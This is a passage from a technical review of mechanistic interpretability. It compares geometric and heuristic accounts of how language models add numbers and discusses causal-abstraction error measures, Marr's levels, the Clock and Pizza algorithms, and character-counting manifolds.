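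We can still translate the second circuit into the original algorithm by defining $B_2$ as 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. Setting $B_1$ to 0 then corresponds to a much more complicated change in the second circuit, in which we fix $D_1$ at 0 and rewire $D_2$ to be 1 if the second pair is mismatched and 0 otherwise. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but they do not think every such claim explains much. An explanation should also help predict what the system will do with new inputs, and an artificial translation may not.

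The problem of multiple descriptions also arises in practice. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms aligned with the same network and one algorithm aligned with several subspaces.

### What the accounts of addition would have to show

To count as a causal abstraction, the geometric account needs variables for the position of each operand and the sum on each circle, and variables for the linear parts. Its alignment map would rotate the activations at a given layer, read off the angles in a few planes, and discard the remaining directions. The heuristic account needs one variable per neuron, which is on only when the neuron's rule fits the prompt. It needs no rotation, but it discards exactly how active each neuron is. Both accounts simplify the same activations but discard different information.

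The earlier example with ten neurons, one for each last digit, shows that both simplifications can work at once. With the threshold at 0.9, only one neuron is active for each sum, and always at the same strength, so recording only whether each neuron is on loses no information. Recording only the total on the circle also loses nothing, because that total is all that later layers receive from these neurons.

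With the threshold at 0.4, a sum of 22 also activates the neurons for 1 and 3, which makes the heuristic description slightly less accurate than the geometric one. The geometric description still loses nothing that later layers could use. The heuristic description would treat the neuron for 3 as off, because 22 does not fit the rule "the sum ends in 3", and would predict that setting this neuron to zero changes nothing. Setting it to zero would actually shift the total towards 1, so the heuristic description would be wrong about the intermediate position. It would still be right about the answer, because the nearest digit would still be 2.

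An exact abstraction also has to match the network when nobody intervenes, including its mistakes. The Clock algorithm, executed perfectly, gets all of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, but GPT-J gets about a fifth of them wrong, so the algorithm can be an exact abstraction of GPT-J only on the sums the model gets right. For this reason, researchers generally settle for a version of the condition that tolerates some error.

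Several of the experiments on Llama-3 models with eight billion parameters amount to interchange interventions or come close to them:

| What the algorithm stores | What the researchers changed | How often the predicted answer followed |
|---|---|---|
| The sum, as one variable | 16 directions, swapped between prompts (Feucht and colleagues) | 96.6% |
| The two operands, separately | One operand, swapped just before the model computes the sum (Feucht and colleagues) | 62–64% |
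| The sum, as positions on circles | The periodic features, set directly (Juan and colleagues) | 52% |
| The digits of the sum | Groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds (Baeumel and colleagues) | 51%, 33% and 68.5% |

The least specific algorithm gets the highest score. The score shows that Llama has a small subspace from which later layers get the answer, but it doesn't identify how Llama adds, because any method of adding would produce a sum somewhere. The swap would also succeed if the subspace held the two operands side by side, as in BERT, though Feucht and colleagues' experiments with the angles of the sum make that unlikely. Those experiments needed enlarged circles, which put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, so they are weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

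The low scores for digits do not rule out a digit-by-digit algorithm, because Baeumel and colleagues swapped whole neurons. In the network that compared pairs, an algorithm that scored 60% with groups of neurons scored 100% after a rotation. To find out whether the same is true for digits, somebody would have to repeat the experiment, swapping directions in activation space instead of neurons.

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched artificial helix vectors into GPT-J. Their results support the variables for the operands' positions, but they measured a change in logits, not how often the predicted answer had the highest logit. They also changed all the circles of a number together. Changing only some of them would be a stricter test, because competing algorithms would then predict different answers.

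For example, suppose we run the model on "18 + 4 =" but replace the short circles of 18, those with periods 2, 5 and 10, with those of 31, leaving its long circle and linear part unchanged. The sum's short circles should now represent a number that ends in 5, while its long circle should still represent 22. The Clock algorithm would answer 25, the closest number to 22 that ends in 5. If the model instead used the short circles as the units digit in a column addition, it would in effect add 11 and 4 and answer 15. If the short circles carried the whole number, it would answer 35. Because these answers differ, at most one of the three descriptions could be exact.

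Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristic account differently, by ablating neurons. Setting a neuron to zero is a reasonable way to switch off its rule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat ablation as a test of a causal model with only three variables. Ablation can show that a component matters, but a full model of the heuristics would also predict *which* wrong answer appears. One could switch off every neuron for "the sum ends in 2", add up what the remaining neurons contribute to each logit, and check whether the model gives the number with the highest total.

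Researchers could also test whether it is enough to describe each neuron as on or off. They would replace each neuron's activation with its average on prompts that fit its rule if the current prompt fits, and with its average on the other prompts if it doesn't. If the model still answered "22" and still responded correctly to swaps between prompts, the rules would capture what matters about the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test of the geometric account with fitted waves in GPT-J.

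## Approximate abstraction: how much error a faithful description may have

Neither account of addition is exact. GPT-J makes mistakes that the Clock algorithm would not, and the rules in the heuristic account do not fully describe every important neuron. To call either account faithful, we have to allow some error and decide how to measure it.

### Measuring the error

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) extended the theory of causal abstraction to descriptions that are only roughly right, which they consider the normal case in science. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases but still very useful. Their main example is a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to two variables. One state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, and the model predicts approximately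 how wind causes it.

For an exact abstraction, changing the network and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm. Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the two results are. For a prompt $x$ and an intervention $i$, the error is

$$\text{error}(x,i)=d\big(\tau(\text{Run}(L_i,x)),\ \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)},x)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between two settings of the algorithm's variables. If the error is never larger than some number $\alpha$, the algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network with error $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the abstraction is exact.

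Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, because people care about different variables. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answer can ignore the intermediate steps. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs, with a distance of 0 if the network and the algorithm agree and 1 if they don't, so an IIA of 95% is an average error of 0.05.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to letting researchers choose the distance. Choosing one requires deciding how much each high-level variable matters, when researchers have only just invented those variables. If researchers know exactly what they want the description for, they could test it on that task directly. Rischel and Weichwald prefer a measure based on information theory that doesn't require this choice.

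We then have to choose how to combine the errors from many tests. The strictest option is to take the largest. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages each intervention's error over prompts, weighted by how likely each prompt is, and then takes the largest average. Another version, useful when small errors are acceptable, measures the probability that the error reaches some threshold.

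Beckers and colleagues also consider interventions that can be carried out in many ways, and they average over those ways, weighted by how likely each is. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not normally superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average comes out right. Similarly, a reasonable way to set the last digit of a sum to 2 inside a network is to copy activations from a real prompt such as "15 + 7 =". Choosing strange activations that happen to translate into a 2 is more like superheating one corner of the room. All of these definitions still use the worst-case high-level intervention, whereas IIA averages over the interventions as well.

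To see how much these choices matter, suppose a description predicts a model's answers to 10,000 prompts and gets 500 wrong. Its prediction is off by 10 in 450 of those cases and by 100 in the other 50.

| How we measure the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Any wrong prediction counts as 1, worst case | 1 |
| Any wrong prediction counts as 1, average | 0.05 |
| Difference between the two numbers, worst case | 100 |
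| Difference between the two numbers, average | 0.95 |
| Share of prompts where the difference is at least 50 | 0.5% |

In the first row, a description with a single mistake scores no better than one that is always wrong. The average is more informative, but it depends on which prompts we include. Suppose the 500 mistakes are exactly the prompts whose first number is between 95 and 99. The description is never wrong if we test only first numbers below 50, wrong 10% of the time if we test only those from 50 to 99, and always wrong if we test only 97.

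The distance between two answers also can't always be their numerical difference, because when GPT-J gets a sum wrong, it answers with a number only somewhat more than half the time. In the other cases, one would have to decide how far "22" is from an answer that isn't a number.

### Four scores on four scales

The two sides of the dispute use different measures, and none of them is the worst-case error:

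| Score | Result | What it counts | A score of 0 means | A full score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.96 | the right answer's logit relative to the highest | same as with every component averaged out | same as the full model |
| Logit difference recovered (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 7.21 of 8.34, or 86% | the rise in the right answer's logit | no rise | same rise as with the real vector |
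| Accuracy with fitted neurons (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | about 75% | right answers | no right answers | as many as with the same neurons' real inputs |
| IIA (Feucht and colleagues' swaps of the sum) | 96.6% | swaps that give the predicted answer | none do | all do |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.96 and the 75% that the heuristic account is more faithful. The 0.96 comes from this formula:

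$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is this ratio when only the circuit is active and everything else is set to its average, and $NL(\emptyset)$ is the ratio when everything is set to its average. $NL(M)$, the ratio for the full model, is always 1 because Nikankin and colleagues tested only prompts that the model answers correctly.

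Suppose that, for "18 + 4 =", the circuit gives "12" the highest logit, 20, and "22" a logit of 19. With everything averaged out, the highest logit is 10 and "22" gets 5. Then $NL(c)$ is 0.95, $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.5, and $F$ is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.90, even though the circuit gets the sum wrong. Adding 20 to every logit would lower this score to 0.85 without changing any probability.

The 0.96 also doesn't measure whether any neuron follows a rule. The circuit that scored it includes every MLP and leaves out only attention heads. It keeps six heads for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication, where it still reaches only 0.90. All of these numbers are compatible with Llama3-8B adding by combining angles. Nikankin and colleagues provide better evidence for the rules by ablating the neurons whose rules fit a prompt, but that experiment uses a different score.

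The logit difference tests at least the geometric account's claim about how the model represents the operands, but it doesn't show whether the right answer has the highest logit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark ablated neurons in GPT-J, they found that ablating some of them raised the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. They suspect that the ablation raised the logit a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, but they did not investigate this.

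The 75% figure measures correct answers, which makes it a stricter test than the other two. It is also relative to the accuracy of a network that Kantamneni and Tegmark had already reduced to its most important 1% of neurons. That network answered about 80% of the prompts correctly, so with the fitted waves it answers roughly 60% correctly.

Part of this loss could come from very small errors in the waves. Beckers and colleagues prove that approximating a detailed model and then simplifying it exactly can increase the approximation error, by a factor that depends on how much the alignment map magnifies small differences. If "22" has a logit of 20.0 and "12" has 19.9, a change of 0.2 in one logit can change the answer. GPT-J often gives high logits to numbers that are off by 10, so similarly small errors could change its answers. Without knowing how close the logits were, we can't tell whether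 the fitted waves describe the neurons badly or describe them well but narrowly miss the answer.

IIA has the advantage of directly counting errors in the algorithm's predictions, but what makes a score high depends on the variable being swapped. Suppose researchers swap only the circle with period 2, which records whether the sum is even. About half of random pairs of addition problems have sums that are both even or both odd, and for these the algorithm predicts no change. A swap that had no effect on the network would therefore score about 50%. If they swap the whole sum, the same ineffective swap would score less than 1%, because two random addition problems with numbers below 100 rarely have the same sum.

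Neither group has run the comparison needed to rank the two accounts. Researchers would need to use each account to predict the same network's answers under the same prompts and interventions, then count each account's mistakes.

### What correct answers hide

Both groups patched only on prompts that the model answers correctly. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to find the parts that produce correct answers, and it reduces noise. But it removes every case in which a perfect algorithm would give a different answer from the model.

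Take a description that always predicts the right sum. On the filtered prompts it makes no mistakes unless somebody intervenes. On all prompts it is wrong exactly as often as the model is:

| Model and task | Mistakes of a description that always predicts the right answer |
|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, addition up to 300 + 300 | 3% |
| GPT-J, addition up to 99 + 99 | 19.5% |
| GPT-J, addition up to 300 + 300 | 77% |
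| Pythia-6.9B, subtraction with numbers up to 300 | 96% |

The filter makes little difference for Llama3-8B. For Pythia-6.9B, the subtraction circuit describes the model's behavior on one prompt in 25, and nobody knows whether the same parts produce its answers to the other 24.

Filtering also changes the mixture of prompts. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models have more trouble with larger numbers, so their tests contained fewer large sums than the full set of 10,000. If a description works less well for large sums, filtering will inflate its score.

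Both papers examine the models' mistakes, but neither used its description to predict which wrong answer a model would give to a particular sum. This would be a demanding test, because a description that only produces correct answers would fail it.

### How far two good descriptions can disagree

If two descriptions are both nearly right about the same network, they cannot disagree with each other very often. Suppose that, on the same set of tests, the first mispredicts the network's answer in at most a share $e_1$ of cases and the second in at most a share $e_2$. Whenever both are right, both predict the network's actual answer, so they agree. They can only disagree when at least one of them is wrong, and therefore

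$$\text{share of tests on which they disagree}\ \le\ e_1+e_2$$

For example, if one description is wrong on 500 of 10,000 tests and the other on 800, they disagree on at most 1,300 tests, which happens when they are never wrong on the same test. If the second is also wrong on all 500 tests that the first gets wrong, they disagree on between 300 and 800, depending on how often they make the same wrong prediction.

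The bound is useful only when both errors are small. If two descriptions each fail half of the tests, they could disagree on every test. We also can't apply the bound to the published scores for the two accounts of addition, because those scores don't count mispredictions on a shared set of tests.

Rischel and Weichwald prove a similar result for simplifying a model in steps. If the first step has an error of $e$ and the second an error of $e'$, the total error is at most $e+e'$. This holds for their measure of error, but not for every plausible one. In their counterexample, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and they simplify the model by removing the influence of one and then the other. They measure how much this changes the prediction for both machines at their highest setting, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions.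 The individual steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error of both together is 1.52. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest level in 39% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the final model.

Each step looked harmless, but together they ruined the prediction. The same could happen if someone simplifies a network into a set of neurons, then simplifies the neurons into rules, and checks each step only against the one before. Counting the wrong answers each step introduces avoids this problem, because the total can't exceed the sum of those counts.

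Two descriptions can disagree by any amount outside the tests. The Clock algorithm and column addition give the same answer to every sum, but in the earlier example of swapping the short circles of 18 for those of 31, the Clock algorithm predicts 25 and column addition predicts 15.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider an algorithm that predicts 70% of interchange interventions correctly. The algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest a third possibility, that the network follows the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on the others.

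They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes on all 1,000 possible inputs. They then used distributed alignment search to test seven simple algorithms at every layer. Three each store one of the numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, three each store the sum of two numbers, and one stores the sum of all three. The last one had perfect IIA at every layer, but it is trivial because it only requires the layer to contain enough information to determine the answer.

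Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added all of them. In between, every algorithm except the trivial one was only partly right. The algorithm that stores $X+Y$ scored better than those that store $X+Z$ or $Y+Z$, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot see $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs among the algorithms:

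1. They choose a minimum IIA, such as 90%.
2. For each algorithm, they look for a large group of inputs among which swaps succeed at least that often.
3. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs and repeat.
4. They assign whatever remains to the trivial algorithm.

The *strength* of a description is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. There is a trade-off between strength and faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm always gives a perfect IIA but explains nothing. Assigning them all to one non-trivial algorithm explains more but produces more errors.

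In layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%, but the difference disappeared at 80%. The second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", gave similar results. The network might evaluate these from the inside out, or it might first move the outer "not" inside the brackets. In one comparison at layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs with a perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the minimum IIA was 80%, even the single algorithms covered every input.

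These numbers call for some caution because the method assigns inputs to groups after checking which swaps succeed. The inputs in a group need not share any property that a person could state, and the minimum applies only to swaps within a group. A combination can therefore do better partly because it has more freedom to fit the results. The evidence would be more convincing if a simple rule, such as "$X$ is at most 3", predicted which algorithm the network uses for a given input.

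For addition, an obvious rule to try is whether both numbers are below 100, since GPT-J appears to represent larger numbers differently. The geometric account might be accurate only for the smaller numbers. The heuristic account might then better describe sums with larger numbers, or all sums. Pîslar and colleagues' approach could also test whether the Clock is only one of several methods, by measuring how many sums the Clock covers at a given IIA.

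### Do the scores detect wrong descriptions?

A score is useful only if wrong descriptions score badly. This is hard to check on language models, because nobody knows the correct description. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s computer chip and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also made versions in which the description was wrong.

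Scores that only compare outputs, or only check what information a system contains, did not reliably distinguish right descriptions from wrong ones. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, though not all of them did well. Méloux and colleagues designed six further cases with subtle errors, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two. IIA compares only the final outputs after interventions, so a description can be wrong about the intermediate steps and still have a perfect IIA.

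They propose a new score, the *causal abstraction error*, which detected all six. It is the average distance between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions, which can change several variables at once. It also includes random changes to the parts of the system that the description leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts don't matter. In one of the six cases, a hidden variable influenced the ones in the description, and including random changes to the omitted parts raised the error from close to 0 to close to 1.

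Both accounts of addition leave out most of the network, so this check applies to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark did part of the check, because replacing a number's whole vector with a point on the helix also removes everything else in that vector. Nikankin and colleagues set the components outside their circuit to their averages. This is a weaker test than varying them, since a component could have no effect on the answer at its average and still change it at other values.

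Random changes can also be too severe. In one of the six cases, they pushed the system into unusual states and made the correct description look worse. Random noise would probably disrupt a language model too, so it might be fairer to give the left-out parts values from other prompts.

The new score's six-out-of-six success is also less conclusive than it looks, because the same researchers designed both the score and the cases. Only two of the ten systems have any left-out parts to change, and the only neural network among them did not learn its program from data.

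Their result about the number of tests depends less on these choices. In the small transformer, which ranks the numbers in a sequence, they tested a description that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. The longer the sequence, the rarer this is, and the number of interventions they needed to detect the error grew in proportion. If a description is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, the probability that $n$ random tests miss every error is

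$$(1-p)^n$$

If a description is wrong on a fraction $p$ of prompts, we need about $3/p$ random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The description that was wrong on 500 of 10,000 prompts needs 59 tests, and one that is wrong on 10 of 10,000 needs about 3,000. Nikankin and colleagues evaluated their circuit on 100 prompts per operation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged their patching results over 100 pairs of prompts. A description that is wrong on 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests without an error.

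## Levels of description and units of analysis

A program's source code and the voltages in the chip that runs it are both correct descriptions of one computation, so we don't have to choose between them. The two accounts of addition might likewise describe one network at different levels, but that depends on what counts as a level.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any system that processes information at three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply his scheme to language models. One of Marr's own examples was a cash register:

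| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | the total price, which must not depend on the order of the items |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | for example, decimal digits added column by column |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | gears or a chip |

At the computational level, both accounts of addition describe the model as computing a sum, but this description may be too simple. Ku and colleagues point out that training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so its answers should also depend on how common they are in text. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Neither account of addition includes this effect of frequency.

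The geometric account describes steps and the heuristic account describes neurons, but both are algorithmic by the standard of people who apply Marr's levels to networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the implementation level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, which we already know completely. Each account names intermediate quantities, and one could write either as a short program, which would add angles for the geometric account and check conditions and add up votes for the heuristic one.

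Ku and colleagues count more kinds of work as implementation-level. They include the study of artificial neurons, but also the geometry of representations and activation patching. Most of what Kantamneni and Tegmark did falls under the last two, so on this reading both accounts belong to the implementation level. The two classifications differ, but neither puts the accounts at different levels.

One can also object to using Marr's levels here at all. An ordinary computer program can run on a different chip with every step unchanged. In a neural network, the weights determine both the steps and the parts that carry them out, so changing either usually changes the other. Ku and colleagues accept that the algorithmic and implementation levels are not clearly separate in networks, and that an explanation of a network may have to span both.

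The line does not always disappear, though. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. After training, they replaced this function with others without changing the weights. With the absolute value, the square or the exponential, the network still got every sum right. With the cube, or with no nonlinear function, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance.

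Squaring makes a neuron active where it used to be silent, so the swap changed most of the neurons' on-and-off patterns, yet the network still gave the same answers. In this network, the waves in the weights are part of the procedure, while the exact cutoff is closer to a replaceable part. A language model uses the same neurons for many other things, so it would probably stop working after such a swap.

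### Less detail or a different unit

The word "level" can also refer to either how much detail a description keeps or which units it uses, and this distinction matters more here than Marr's. Rounding a temperature to the nearest ten degrees loses detail, while converting it from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes only the unit and can always be reversed.

Going from neurons to directions is a translation of this kind, so the new description is no more abstract than the old one. Detail disappears only in a further step, when researchers keep just a few directions or replace activations with rules. This gives four descriptions rather than two levels:

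| | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | the activation of every neuron | every coordinate after a rotation |
| Less detail | which rules apply (heuristic account) | the positions on a few circles (geometric account) |

Both accounts are in the bottom row. Each is a coarse version of the full state, but neither is necessarily a coarse version of the other.

Converting between positions on the circles and a list of the rules that apply requires the full activations. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only when both addends are even. The sums 18 + 4 and 17 + 5 have the same position on every circle, so we can't tell from the position of 22 alone whether this neuron is active. A list of the rules that apply leaves out how strongly each neuron is active and the direction of its output, and the position on the circle depends on both.

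The two accounts use different units, so saying that they are at different levels is not enough to reconcile them. Someone still has to show that the details one account leaves out fit with those the other leaves out. Researchers have come closest to showing this in small networks that learn only modular addition.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition and found the procedure now known as the Clock, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can learn a different procedure. Using addition modulo 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed so that it could not use attention to multiply.

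Both procedures start by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates to get the sum of the angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which requires only addition. For angles $x$ and $y$, that midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{x+y}{2}\Big)$$

On the circle with period 10, 18 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144 degrees, so their midpoint is at 216 degrees, half the sum of the angles. Doubling this gives 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of their sum, 22. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, because the absolute value of a wave repeats twice as often as the wave. Ordinary neurons can compute absolute values much more easily than they can multiply.

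The midpoint also has a length, and this makes the two procedures distinguishable. For a possible answer $c$ and a circle with frequency $w$, the logits are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. It is 0.31 for 18 and 4, and 0 for 18 and 3, which are on opposite sides. The midpoint of 18 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 17 and 2, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the two sums, which end in 1 and 9. The Pizza algorithm needs more circles to handle such pairs.

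Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its mistakes with fewer circles did not depend on the difference. For each of the three circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Since the wrong procedure can fit this well, moderately good fits in language models call for caution.

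Nobody seems to have tested GPT-J for the Pizza's weakness. The test would be worthwhile because Kantamneni and Tegmark place the key step in MLPs and could not find the Clock's multiplication there. If GPT-J uses the Pizza, removing every circle except the one with period 10 should reduce accuracy most on sums like 18 + 3, whose two numbers lie opposite each other on that circle.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the small networks differ this way. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as one object. In both of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one for each procedure, the inputs to these groups formed a filled disc, with more than 99% of their variation in two dimensions. The Pizza predicts this disc, whereas the Clock predicts a circle with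 nothing inside. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

This is a strong result about what enters the neurons. Whether it settles what the whole network does is less clear, because Zhong and colleagues can still tell the two networks apart by measuring their outputs. One team examined groups of neurons and the other examined logits, so part of their disagreement comes from the choice of unit.

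### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem gives the conditions under which remainders identify a number. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that share a remainder. Many of the rules in the heuristic account also pick out cosets, such as "the sum ends in 2".

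A prime modulus such as 67 has no useful cosets, because nothing divides it, yet networks learn to add modulo 67 as easily as modulo 66. To explain this, McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition. Take a neuron whose input is a wave that completes 11 cycles over the whole range of numbers:

| Number | Input, modulo 66 | Input, modulo 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 |
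| 30 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Modulo 66, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so all multiples of 6 give the neuron the same input. Modulo 67, each step of six puts the wave slightly further out of phase. The numbers 0, 6 and 12 still produce nearly the same input, but 60 produces about the same input as 1. An *approximate coset* is a run of numbers reached by steps of six in either direction, whose members are similar but not equivalent.

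The algorithm uses several waves with different frequencies. Each one favours an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and the right answer is the only number that all of them favour strongly. The score for an answer is a sum of cosines, as in the earlier worked example with the four circles of the helix. McCracken and colleagues ask how many frequencies $m$ a network needs for a modulus $n$ if it picks them at random. They want the right answer to lead every other answer by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, and they derive the condition

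$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

If $\rho$ is one half and $\delta$ is about 0.156, this reduces to $m>\ln n$. Five frequencies are then enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for 4,999. The number of frequencies is $O(\log n)$, meaning it grows no faster than the logarithm of the modulus. The derivation relies on an approximation that is poor for large angles, so the exact constants mean little, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable number vectors, which learns all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies for reasons McCracken and colleagues do not know.

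Their evidence that the neurons are waves is strong. In networks without attention, they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and kept perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In transformers with several layers, describing the later neurons also required waves in $a+b$, much as in the later layers of GPT-J. However, training need not produce such clean neurons. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a single neuron trained on this task does not have to settle on one frequency.

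The shared template leaves out whether the network multiplies or takes absolute values, and therefore which pairs of numbers are hard for it. Somebody who knew only the template could not have predicted that one of Zhong and colleagues' networks would fail at particular differences and the other would not. The template also leaves out how many neurons each frequency needs.

The approximate coset claim gets some of its generality from a permissive definition. In the example with 67, the neuron's input is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. Almost any neuron that follows a wave will satisfy this definition, as McCracken and colleagues more or less acknowledge when they explain why their proof is short. The substantive part of the claim is the experimental finding that the neurons follow waves and that a few frequencies suffice.

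McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because the algorithm specifies waves, frequencies and a way of combining them, and a network could add modulo 67 without any of these. It is better classed as a less detailed description at the algorithmic level. Here the notion of "level" does reconcile two descriptions, because the algorithm is what remains of both the Clock and the Pizza after one discards the step on which they differ.

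### Ten features or one curve

The best example from a language model is character counting. In text with a fixed line width, a line breaks whenever the next word would not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is a series of tokens of different lengths.

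They first described the model with features, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition in the same model. Ten features track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. Taken one at a time, the features look like a small set of range rules.

They then averaged the model's vectors for every count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and the counts lay in order along a twisting curve within those directions. In this description, the model measures a line's length by moving along the curve. An attention head compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it nearly lines up with another, so that the match is strongest just before the line is full.

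Gurnee and colleagues call these "dual interpretations" of one object. When they rebuilt the averaged vectors from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. These kinks are the error from describing the curve with only ten features. They also intervened on the six-dimensional subspace containing the curve. Removing it seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within it was enough to change where the model broke the line.

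The two descriptions differ in convenience. Gurnee and colleagues say that features break a mechanism into many small pieces and interactions, and that the curve reduces this "complexity tax". A later study of open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found that automatically generated labels for single features often miss the features' role in counting. But researchers have to know which quantity to look for before they can find a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

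This result does not transfer directly to addition, because the features come from a dictionary trained to find interpretable directions, while Nikankin and colleagues' rules describe the network's own neurons. The existence of a curve also doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer that learned to break lines, removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training and mattered only as the curve formed.

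### When two descriptions are the same one

The ten features and the curve are nearly the same description in different terms. The Clock and the Pizza are distinct descriptions, even though both can fit under one template. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that separates the cases, under which two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

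The Clock and the Pizza differ by this criterion, because a network built on midpoints need not contain any multiplication. Neither is equivalent to the shared template, since the template has implementations that the Clock lacks. Sun and Toneva use the term *interpretive compression* for how much a description's implementations can differ. "The network adds two numbers" has very high compression because it fits every network that adds. A vaguer description is easier to satisfy but gives less information about any one network.

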